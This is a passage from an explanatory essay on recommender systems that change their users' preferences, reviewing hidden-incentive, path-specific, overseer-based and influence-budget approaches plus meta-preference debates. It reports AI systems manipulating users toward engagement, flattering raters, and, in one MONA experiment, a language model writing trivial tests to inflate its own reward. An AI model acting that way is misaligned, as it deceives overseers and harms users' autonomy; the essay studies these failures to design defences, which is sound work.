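Such a test would still leave gaps. The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most social media use happens on phones, so the model would lack data on much of what people saw. The surveys were mainly about politics and experiences on the platforms, but fitting a model of taste also requires data on whether people have become fonder of football or cooking. The last survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so it can't show what would have persisted afterward. Nobody in these experiments spent months with random recommendations, the condition Carroll and colleagues use to define natural preference shifts. A chronological feed is a poor substitute because it contains only posts from accounts the user has chosen to follow, some of which an algorithm recommended.

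Detecting small effects also requires many people. A simple comparison of two equal groups needs about 17,400 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03 standard deviations. If responses to surveys before and after the experiment correlate at 0.8, adjusting for the earlier survey reduces this to about 6,300 per group. In the six-month study, the final survey drew 3,739 responses.

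*What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) says there is little or no published work on how users' experience of a recommender develops over time, including how soon a change to the recommender has an effect and how long that effect lasts after the change ends. The paper describes POPROX, a live news recommender built for research. Its readers use it continually and answer short, regular surveys, so researchers can follow the same people through several experiments.

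### Who can run these experiments

Only the platforms can randomly assign millions of people to different training objectives. When they let outside researchers in, the terms of access affect how independent the research is. In the 2020 election project, the academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no money from Meta and registered their plans in advance. Meta could not block publication, and other researchers can apply for the de-identified data through an academic archive. But Meta still had to agree to the experiments, and its staff worked on them.

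Independent researchers have found ways around this, but each has limits. Paying people to change a setting works only while the platform offers that setting, and Gauthier and colleagues had to rely mostly on participants' own reports that they had kept to it. Browser extensions can reorder the posts a platform has selected and add others, but they can't retrain the platform's recommender. A purpose-built site gives researchers full control, but it has fewer users, and they spend less time on it.

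In the European Union, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to give vetted researchers access to data, including non-public data, to study systemic risks. The detailed rules took effect in October 2025. This access could help most with records of what users were shown, which outsiders otherwise have to collect one browser at a time. The law doesn't let researchers decide who sees which feed, so to study randomized exposure they would still need the platforms' cooperation, their own tools, or records of tests the platforms had already run.

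## Removing the incentive instead of penalizing the shift

To penalize a preference shift, designers have to predict it, choose a baseline and decide how heavily to weight each departure from it. An alternative is to train the recommender so that it has no incentive to change its users. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) distinguish this from giving a system an incentive to keep people as they are, and often prefer that it have no incentive at all. A system with no incentive either way won't interfere when a good argument changes someone's mind. But it also has no incentive to avoid recommendations that change someone as a side effect, which is the main weakness of the approach.

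### Training for the next click only

Myopic training is the simplest version, since a change in the user that pays off next week can't raise the score.

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues show that the incentive to shift preferences depends on the horizon, the number of steps over which training adds up rewards. Suppose a system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who dislikes them at first but becomes a believer after seeing one. The first loses the system 100 points and each later one gains it 100. Over two steps the gain only cancels the loss, so influencing Bob yields a net gain only over three or more. The paper also proves a more general result for simple settings where a user can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. If the changed user yields more reward per step on average, causing the change always increases total reward over a long enough horizon.

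Short horizons create their own incentives, such as recommending clickbait, which gets more clicks today but makes users distrust later recommendations. A myopic system always picks clickbait, while a system with a longer horizon can learn that the lost trust outweighs the extra clicks. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence users.

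Myopia can also greatly reduce engagement. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) gives an example with two categories of content, in which users leave after the first item they dislike. Half the users like each item in the first category with probability 0.95, and the other half with probability 0.1. All users like each item in the second category with probability about 0.8. A myopic system always recommends the second category and gets about 4 likes per user, while always recommending the first would get 9.55. The paper proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large in other examples.

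Nobody's tastes change in this example. The better policy gets its advantage by catering to one half of its users and losing 90% of the other half at the first item. So part of what a platform gives up by staying myopic may be a gain it shouldn't want.

Platforms have commercial reasons to keep the incentive to change users' behaviour. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes Spotify's work on optimizing for listening over months. One approach adds a forecast of how strong a listening habit the user will form with each item. This might serve listeners much better than optimizing for clicks, but it makes a change in the user's behaviour part of the target.

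### How selection can undo myopia

Krueger and colleagues use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users like, or by driving some users away so that the rest are easier to predict. The shift may be welcome. For example, a collision warning system that works well changes its own data by preventing crashes.

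They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it didn't exist. Myopic training only hides the incentive to change users, since changing them would still raise engagement. Other parts of the training process can reveal it again. To find out when this happens, Krueger and colleagues built small test environments, including one based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against its own previous move:

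| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns 0.5 more immediately but lowers the reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Despite the names, cooperation is the unwanted behaviour here, because it stands for giving up reward now to bring about a situation that yields more reward later. A truly myopic learner defects and so passes the test.

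Ordinary myopic learners almost always passed. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often came to cooperate. Each learner was still myopic, but the selection step favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

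Q-learning with $\gamma = 0$ failed even without a selection step. It estimates the value of each move by averaging the rewards that followed that move. Because the agent mostly repeats its previous move, defecting usually follows defecting and earns −0.5, while cooperating usually follows cooperating and earns 0. The averages can then make cooperation look as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs the agent settled into mostly cooperating, though the researchers had to choose the starting conditions to make this possible. Setting the discount factor to zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a system is myopic in practice.

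Another experiment simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article raises interest in its topic, and users visit more often if the top article interests them. The recommenders learned only to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made them accurate sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with it caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

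A company could create the same kind of selection without this algorithm if its engineers trained ten myopic recommenders, tested each for three months and launched the one with the best retention. None of them would plan ahead, but the launch decision would favour any version that happened to change its users in ways that raised retention.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner gives up reward to improve its situation, the benefit goes to the next learner in that copy. In the small tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary myopic training, although cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with small populations. In the news simulation, it didn't noticeably reduce the shift that population-based training caused. The researchers think the method doesn't suit this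 setting, because the copies drift apart and a recommendation that works for one group of users may be wrong for the next.

### Interests that narrow without planning

A perfectly myopic recommender, one that does no planning, can still change people a great deal. Jiang and colleagues used their rule that clicks strengthen an interest to compare five recommenders, each of which picked 5 of 100 items at every step. One, which was myopic, was given the user's exact current interests and always showed the five items that interested the user most. The user's strongest interests soon narrowed to a handful of items that it kept showing.

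Another recommender maximized long-run engagement by picking the five items whose appeal would grow fastest with exposure, and it changed the user's interests fastest of all. Planning therefore made the problem worse in this simulation, but most of the mechanism would have remained without it.

Surprisingly, adding a little noise to the recommender with access to the user's interests sped up the change, because the noise led it to items whose appeal grew faster. Larger amounts of noise slowed the change down again.

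Jiang and colleagues found two remedies that change what the system shows without changing its objective. The system should keep exploring at random, and the catalogue should keep growing so that no item has to appear repeatedly. When the catalogue grew steadily, three of the five recommenders stopped pushing interests to extremes. The two with perfect knowledge, which never explored, still pushed interests to extremes at every growth rate tested. Under the assumed rule for how interests change, a system needs no incentive to shift them, because giving people what they like is enough to make their interests extreme.

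### Leaving the user's change out of the score

Myopic training removes the incentive to change the user, but it also discards all the benefits of planning. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, by Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, proposes letting the system plan ahead while excluding only the part of its reward that comes from changing the user.

The paper applies this to "delicate state", its term for any part of the world that is both subtle and manipulable. State is subtle if it is hard to say what the reward for it should be. For example, there may be no acceptable ranking of political views. State is manipulable if deliberate action can easily cause harm.

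As a third condition, safety requires the state to be stable, so that actions taken for some other purpose are unlikely to have bad side effects. The paper compares a manipulable but stable state to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but could be used as a mallet without opening.

The score of an action $a$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\right]$$

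where $U$ is the total reward, $\bar a$ is a default action, and $Z_{\bar a}$ is the course the user's preferences would take after the default action. Everything else, such as the record of past clicks, follows from $a$ as usual. In the causal diagram, this removes every arrow that leads from the system's action to the user's later preferences.

Take a news feed that shows two clips in a row. The user clicks on a calm clip with probability 0.5 and on an angry one with probability 0.3. Seeing an angry clip raises the second probability to 0.9, and a calm clip changes nothing. With the calm clip as the default, the possible plans score as follows:

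| First clip, second clip | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, calm | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Calm, angry | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 | 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 |
| Angry, calm | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| Angry, angry | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 |

Ordinary long-horizon training favours two angry clips. The path-specific score is calculated as if the user will react to the second clip the way they would after a calm first clip, so making the user angrier adds nothing to the score, and two calm clips score highest.

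The system can still respond to changes that have already happened. In a small test from the paper, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns a reward of 1 and the short way earns 10, but someone is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary learner pushes the person in. An agent trained on the path-specific score takes the long way, because that score is calculated as if the person stays put. But if it pushes the person in by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, a recommender would still serve a user's taste for angry clips if the user had picked it up elsewhere or the recommender had caused it by accident.

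### When side effects are enough

Now suppose the user clicks on angry clips with probability 0.55 from the start, and everything else stays the same. Showing two angry clips has a path-specific score of 1.10, and the next best plans score 1.05. The system shows the angry clips because the user is already slightly more likely to click on them, and that probability still rises to 0.9. The score neither rewards nor penalizes the rise. This user's preferences are not stable in the paper's sense.

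The paper's main experiment has the same problem. It uses Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treats users' interests as delicate, and lets the recommenders build loyalty as before. The recommenders still learn to predict clicks in the usual way, and the path-specific objective changes only the score that determines which of them to copy.

The researchers tried three versions of the default. One held interests at their starting values, one predicted how they would develop under random recommendations, and one assumed that each user's favourite topic would become slightly more appealing at every step. All three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, though the random default did marginally better. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, users' loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15% longer.

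Interests still drifted, even with random recommendations, because in this simulation people always become more interested in what they see. An accurate recommender caused more drift because it kept showing the same people the same topics. Context swapping seemed to help at first because it slowed learning, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and the drift grew.

The method removed the extra drift from the selection step and left the drift that comes from recommending well. The paper suggests that political views might be fairly stable, since people are already influenced in many directions. It also says that stability is hard to prove, and gives the example of a user for whom the most interesting content is also radicalizing.

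### Why this route also needs a model

Designers who remove the incentive still have to model how preferences change, because the path-specific score combines two histories, and no user can live through both. In the example, the click record comes from showing the angry clip first, and the preferences come from showing the calm one first.

With only one step, an experiment can measure the effect. Over several steps, what the user does with the first clip affects both the click record and later preferences. The score can then depend on how the same person would have treated two different first clips. Suppose half of users would watch the angry clip if shown it, and half would watch the calm clip if shown it. The share who would watch whichever clip they were shown could be anything from zero to half. A randomized trial, however large, can't narrow that range, because each person sees only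 one first clip.

In their experiments, the researchers avoid this problem by using a simulator, where they can run both histories for the same user. On a real platform, designers would need a learned simulator or extra assumptions about how the two histories are related. If the default were a random recommender, they would have to predict much the same natural path that Carroll and colleagues estimate in their 2022 paper, from logs with the same gaps. Holding preferences at their current values avoids that prediction but is a cruder approximation, and designers still need to know those preferences.

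They also have to decide what goes into the diagram. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the general strategy as hiding incentives by training with a causal model that wrongly leaves out the system's influence on some part of the user. The paper adds that the right variables and arrows for a given training setup are often unclear. For example, letting the system influence users' loyalty makes sense for a news service, but on a gambling site loyalty may be the first thing to protect.

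### Rewarding clicks from a fixed user

Everitt and colleagues propose a special case of this idea, in which the system is rewarded for the clicks predicted by a fixed user model. The reward assumes that preferences stay where they were when the model was trained. In the news feed example, the model would predict 0.3 for the second angry clip no matter what the system had shown first. The system still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to look for content that suits the user.

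This approach has the advantage of not needing a forecast of how tastes would change. Its drawback is the staleness that Kasirzadeh and Evans object to, since the model can't adapt when a user becomes interested in politics on their own. The path-specific version that starts from current preferences at each decision would adapt to this user, but its starting preferences would also include any shift the system had caused by then.

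Staleness can harm users as well as make a feed dull. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user, Charlie, likes to hear at a time when he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. If it then plans whole conversations to satisfy the preferences he had then, it may encourage those patterns even though he would otherwise have come to question them. Keeping him unwell would be a side effect of the highest-scoring replies and would not itself raise the chatbot's score.

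Retraining the model every month, the obvious fix, makes the target reflect the system's earlier influence. By the time of an update, Charlie may sincerely ask for more of the same, and the new model will record this as his preference. If engineers choose between systems by how well they perform after an update, they may also restore the incentive that keeping the model fixed had removed, much as population-based training did.

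### Foresight from an overseer

A more recent method is meant to recover some of what myopic training loses. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) train a system on its immediate reward plus an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person or another model, but must not base this judgement on what happened after the action. The paper proves that this gives the system an incentive to control its present reward and the overseer's approval, but no incentive to control later states or rewards.

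In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write trivial tests, so its measured reward rose while its code did badly on independent tests. With the new method, its measured reward was lower but its code was much better.

Farquhar and colleagues did not test a recommender, but in one, an editor or a model that imitates an editor could approve of playing a listener an unfamiliar genre, the kind of exploration that myopic training alone doesn't reward. Spotify's forecast of listening habits would not be a suitable source of approval if it had learned from how earlier recommendations changed people's listening. Farquhar and colleagues found that when approval depends on outcomes, a system can again learn to exploit its reward over several steps.

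The method doesn't prevent single-step problems such as chatbot flattery and clickbait, which are rewarded immediately. A system trained with it also can't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. The researchers advise against using the method for today's systems, whose risks they consider limited.

### How the two approaches compare

Removing an incentive can be nearly equivalent to penalizing a shift. A path-specific objective with random recommendations as its default is almost the same as the version of Carroll and colleagues' penalized objective that counts only natural preferences, and the 2024 paper puts both in the same category. They differ mainly in where the natural path begins. Carroll and colleagues start it from the user's estimated initial preferences, so a shift that happened months ago still counts. The path-specific version restarts it from the user's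 present state at each decision, so it gives the recommender no incentive to undo earlier changes, good or bad. The same is true of a penalty that compares only the latest slate with a random one.

| Approach | What designers need | Changes it permits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic training | A training process with no selection for later results | Any that come from serving today's tastes | Clickbait, narrowing interests, lost engagement |
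| Fixed user model | A model of what the original user would click | Any that come from serving the original tastes | Goes stale and can hold people back |
| Path-specific objective | Current preferences and a forecast under the default | Side effects of any size | Harmful side effects |
| Penalty | Forecasts under the new policy and the baseline, and a weight | Small ones, or ones that pay enough | Discourages welcome changes, and can miss harmful ones if the model is wrong |

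A penalty can also prevent harmful side effects, but only if it is large enough. For the user who starts at 0.55, Carroll and colleagues' equal weights give two angry clips a score of 1.22, against 1.05 for the next best plans, so the penalized system would show them too. A direct penalty on the change in the user would prevent this only if it subtracted more than about 1.14 points of engagement for each point of change in the click probability.

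Designers could also limit preference shifts regardless of how much engagement they would produce. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit called bounded influence, which caps how far a system may move someone's preferences from a baseline path, both at each step and in total. With a cap of 0.2 on the change in click probability, the system couldn't show either of the two users in the example an angry clip first. The cap doesn't depend on the system's incentives, so it would also cover side effects, and it leaves room for small or gradual changes. But it relies on the same forecasts as a penalty, and someone has to choose the cap.

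## Which changes of preference are objectionable

Suppose a recommender leads one user to love opera and another to take up gambling. If both users' preferences end up equally far from their trusted paths, penalizing or capping the recommender's influence treats the two changes alike, though the users may see a large difference between them.

### Shifts that users welcome

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, raise this objection to the penalty, to path-specific objectives and to fixed user models. They find penalizing the wrong kind of shift promising, but object to defining the right kind as whatever happens under random recommendations, because some users like how a recommender is changing their tastes. A perfect causal model could show that the recommender caused a shift and how large it was,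 but not whether the user welcomed it.

Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes how the BBC journalist Ellie House realized that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Brown regards this as a gain in self-knowledge. A model fitted to clicks could still register the change as a preference shift, and the change might never have happened with random recommendations, so a penalty could discourage the recommendations that led to it.

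Ashton and Franklin therefore want designers to learn users' meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. They distinguish four cases:

| | Likes the thing | Dislikes the thing |
|---|---|---|
| Likes having this preference | Righteous pleasure | Righteous hatred |
| Dislikes having this preference | Guilty pleasure | Guilty hatred |

Someone has a guilty pleasure if they enjoy a film but wish they didn't, and a guilty hatred if they dislike exercise and dislike that about themselves.

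People don't always want to lose their guilty pleasures, so designers also need to know how people want their preferences to develop. One of the paper's authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because they feel they are missing good food. A recommender can fail this person by strengthening the dislike, or by never suggesting anything that might overcome it. Penalizing departures from the natural path helps prevent the first failure but can cause the second.

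People also care about how a change comes about, which Franklin and colleagues call having preference-change preferences. The mushroom hater might happily learn from cookery videos, yet object to an app that waits until they are tired and hungry to show them mushroom recipes. Both could produce the same taste for mushrooms, so a measure of distance would score them the same. Secrecy is one reason to object, because people who don't notice an influence can't correctly understand why they want what they want. Ashton and Franklin add that manipulation doesn't have to be secret, so the app could still be manipulative even if it were clearly labelled.

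Franklin and colleagues say in a footnote, however, that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one. A football fan who vaguely feels that they ought to watch more news might be annoyed by a feed that acted on that feeling.

### Finding out what users want to want

Clicks and watch time are poor evidence of meta-preferences. Brown imagines someone who stops scrolling and watches a video for twelve seconds. The log would be the same whether the person enjoys such videos, thinks they are a waste of time, is watching out of hatred, or stopped because their spouse was talking.

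But other behaviour can be more informative. In an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song that Brown cites, people could set limits on their own screen time that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, and screen time fell by an average of 22 minutes a day. A platform that offered choices like this could learn something about people's meta-preferences from what they do.

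Some people may already act on their meta-preferences in ways that mislead a model. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh study "reactive users", who sometimes deliberately ignore a recommendation to keep it from changing them too much. Suppose someone trying to give up gambling skips a poker stream because they would enjoy it. A conditional logit treats the skip as evidence that they don't like poker. The system would then recommend less poker, which is what this person wants, but its estimate of their preferences would be wrong.

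### Asking for consent

Ashton and Franklin propose that if a recommender could predict how an item would change a user's preferences, it could ask the user's permission before showing it. They compare this with film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid it. The recommender could also show users the preferences it has inferred. If it wrongly listed someone as a fan of 1970s musicals, that person could correct it, and the system could treat the clicks behind the mistake as an anomaly.

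Asking users to consent to individual recommendations probably wouldn't achieve much, since a shift can come from hundreds of recommendations that each have very little effect. It would be better to ask whether they are happy with how the feed is likely to change their preferences over the next six months. The platform would need the same long-range forecast for this question as for the penalty, and if the forecast were wrong, the users' consent would be uninformed.

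The question can also influence the answer. *Constructive Alignment* points out that people often work out their preferences while answering, and that wording matters. For example, people look more favourably on a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. A platform that profits when users say yes would have a reason to choose wording that makes them more likely to say it.

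Ashton and Franklin concede a more basic weakness, that a recommender could change the meta-preferences themselves. Suppose a user disapproves of gambling and would refuse permission for anything that made it more appealing. The system could first show documentaries that present poker as a respectable game of skill, and ask for permission once the disapproval had faded. The user would be answering sincerely throughout. If consent leads to more engagement, a causal path runs from recommendation to meta-preference to consent to reward, so asking for consent can create an incentive to change the user's meta-preferences.

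How easily a recommender could do this is unknown. Ashton and Franklin, citing the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's 2019 book on choosing for changing selves, say that meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch, but not their wish to be healthy. A chronic illness might change even that wish, and Ashton and Franklin relate such changes to what the philosopher L. A. Paul (2014) calls transformative experiences. Stability would help protect meta-preferences, but a feed that someone uses every day for years has a long time to change them.

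### A warning flag or a definition of harm

The 2022 method ignores meta-preferences, but this is defensible because a flag is only a reason to look more closely. If a new recommender seems likely to create thousands of opera lovers, someone can investigate, find that the users are delighted, and release it anyway. Ignoring meta-preferences then results in some false alarms.

I find this convincing for monitoring but much less so for training.

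In monitoring, a person decides what to do about each flag. Nobody reviews individual cases when the penalty is part of the training objective, so the policy learns to avoid creating opera lovers just as it learns to avoid creating gamblers. Training therefore treats distance from the trusted paths as harm, even if the designers didn't intend it to.

Objectionable shifts can also go unflagged. If a user would drift into gambling even with random recommendations, and would hate for that to happen, a recommender that lets it happen isn't flagged because it stays close to the natural path.

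Designers could use meta-preferences to extend the list of trusted paths. For the mushroom hater, they could add a path that ends in liking mushrooms. This would work only if they penalized the distance to the nearest trusted path instead of using the published sum.

### When the reward function itself changes

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues ask what a system should optimize if designers know exactly how people change. The usual model in reinforcement learning, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. They replace it with a dynamic reward Markov decision process:

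$$\langle S, \Theta, A, T, R_\theta \rangle$$

$S$ is the set of states of the world, and $A$ is the set of actions the system can take. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states a person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's judgement, such as beliefs and moods. The transition rule $T(s', \theta' \mid s, \theta, a)$ gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, so the system's actions can change both. Each cognitive state $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$.

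A person in one cognitive state can also judge what happens in another. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what their friends should let them do when drunk. The framework includes these judgements, whereas an engagement score records only how the user responds at the time.

One of the paper's examples is Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she values a step without a nudge at 10 and a step with one at −100. When energized, she values them at −100 and 100, even for times when she will be tired. Over three steps, two simple policies score as follows:

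| Policy | Judged by tired Diana | Judged by energized Diana | Each step judged by Diana as she is then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never nudge | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Always nudge | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case like this normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

The numbers are the same as in the example of Bob, whom a system can turn into a conspiracy theorist, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat Diana and Bob the same way. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, although nudging someone who has said no is arguably paternalistic. This supports Ashton and Franklin's objection, since even complete knowledge of how people change and how they value each action isn't enough to distinguish the two cases.

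Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences, might help distinguish objectionable changes from acceptable ones. When she is tired, Diana dislikes exercise but may wish she liked it more. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and is probably glad that he does. The framework can't express this difference directly, because its reward functions assign values to actions, not to changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest extending the framework.

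Even then, someone would have to decide when to ask people about their meta-preferences. Once Bob believes in the conspiracies, he is probably glad that he does. Relying on his earlier meta-preferences would protect him, but under the same rule, a teenager's pride in hating classical music would make it objectionable for them to come to like it later. Carroll and colleagues cite George's (2001) argument that meta-preferences can still be used to judge a person's welfare as long as they don't change along with ordinary preferences, but Bob's probably would.

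### Which self each objective favours

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives by whose judgement they use:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Where something similar is in use or proposed | Best policy for tired Diana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The self at each step | Long-horizon recommenders | Always nudge |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Chatbots trained on human ratings | Always nudge |
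| Initial reward | The self at the start | Learning a reward model once, then optimizing it | Never nudge |
| Natural shifts | The self that would have existed without the system | The 2022 penalty and path-specific objectives | Never nudge |
| Constrained real-time reward | The self at each step, with no influence allowed | Proposed in the 2024 paper | Never nudge |
| Myopic reward | The present self, for one step only | Most deployed recommenders | Never nudge |
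| Privileged reward | One self that the designers choose | Attempts to correct for cognitive biases | Depends on the choice |
| At least as good as inaction | Every possible self | Proposed in the 2024 paper | Never nudge |

The matches with real training methods are loose because they assume, for instance, that a system can infer a person's cognitive state from what it observes and that everyone changes by the same rules. The 2022 penalty also mixes the current, initial and natural selves.

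Final reward gives a system the most freedom to influence people, because it excludes any objection that the person no longer holds by the end. Even with a single step, nudging Diana scores 100, compared with 10 for leaving her alone. A chatbot's raters also judge its answer after reading it, so an answer that persuades them can score well for that reason alone.

Maximising real-time reward can lead a system to influence a person even when no version of that person wants it. In another example from the paper, a person starts out valuing inaction at 5 and influence at 0. Influence changes them into someone who values inaction at 25 and influence at 20, and inaction changes them back. Both selves prefer inaction. Over three steps, leaving the person alone gives a total reward of 15, while influencing them twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

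A defender of real-time reward could say that higher reward means the influenced person is better off. That assumes a point of reward represents the same benefit to the influenced and uninfluenced selves, which philosophers and economists dispute. It also assumes that a system could measure that benefit, which seems hard when the only evidence is what each self reports or clicks on.

Giving each self a weight has a similar problem. Carroll and colleagues discuss Paul's view that decisions that change the self have no rational basis, and Pettigrew's reply that people can decide by a weighted average of what their different selves value. For Diana, the average favours nudging if energized Diana gets more than about 35% of the weight. Carroll and colleagues consider Pettigrew's proposal a significant step forward, but they don't see how to choose the weights in practice, and they warn that reconsidering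 the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

### At least as good as doing nothing

The last objective in the table avoids comparing one self with another. Carroll and colleagues call a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta$$

where $EU_\theta$ is the expected total reward as judged in cognitive state $\theta$, and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve for one self without making it worse for another.

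This allows some influence. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career was chosen, but the present Taylor and both possible future Taylors agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career.

For Diana, doing nothing is the only policy that passes. Every nudge leaves tired Diana 110 points worse off than doing nothing would, however much energized Diana would gain, and one objecting self is enough to rule out a policy. Doing nothing always passes because the test compares each policy with doing nothing.

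The selves that can object to a change include every self the system could produce. Suppose a feed could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but its designers want it to teach him to check sources instead. Bob may welcome the lessons, but the conspiracy theorist he could become would object, so the lessons fail the test even if he never becomes that person. The more ways a system can change people, the more potential objectors there are.

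A recommender also has to show something, so it has no obvious way of doing nothing. The test therefore depends on the same disputed choice of baseline as the penalty. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious system or decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic because people help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

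### A budget for influence

Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that a test as cautious as this one would often recommend inaction in practice. They accept that AI systems will change people, and their cap on influence applies to the gap between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy $\pi$ and under a baseline policy $\pi_0$:

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

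Here $\theta_t$ stands for the person's preferences at step $t$, and $d$ is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if

$$\Delta(t) \leq \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for all } t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_t \Delta(t) \leq B$$

So $\delta_{\max}$ limits the gap at each step, and $B$ is a budget for the whole period.

The per-step limit caps the gap between a user's preferences and the baseline at each step, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. Suppose a user's chance of clicking on gambling clips would stay at 0.10 under the baseline, and $\delta_{\max}$ is 0.2. The limit allows a feed to raise that chance to 0.30 overnight, but not to raise it by 0.02 a day for eleven days, because the gap would then be 0.22. A limit on speed would cap how much the gap grows from one step to the next.

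The budget has the opposite bias, since it counts a lasting change again at every step. If $B$ is 1, a permanent shift of 0.2 uses up the budget in five days, and one of 0.01 uses it up in a hundred. Any budget therefore has to suit the length of the period, or it will eventually rule out every lasting change.

Comparing averages can also miss large shifts. Suppose political views run from −1 to 1, and a user would stay at 0 under the baseline. A feed that is equally likely to push this user to −0.8 or to 0.8 leaves the expected view at 0, so $\Delta$ is zero even though the user is certain to end up near an extreme. Averaging the size of each possible shift would catch this.

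*Constructive Alignment* is a sketch with no experiments, and it leaves open the distance measure, both limits and the baseline. The choice of baseline alone can decide whether a change is within the limits. A mathematics app that gives children a love of algebra might exceed any reasonable limit compared with having no app, but stay well within it compared with a human tutor, which the paper suggests as a possible standard for education. The paper also acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when someone's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence, because protecting their agency may then require a large change.

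The limits that the paper calls "meta-preferences" are constraints on the system and needn't match what a particular user wants. An influence budget counts welcome and unwelcome changes equally, so Ashton and Franklin's objection applies to it too. Another of the paper's constraints comes closer to answering that objection by requiring that people, looking back at the end, don't regret how things went. On its own, this constraint has the same flaw as final reward, since a system could satisfy it by changing the person who looks back. The influence budget would limit how much the system could change that person, provided that someone had chosen sensible numbers for it.
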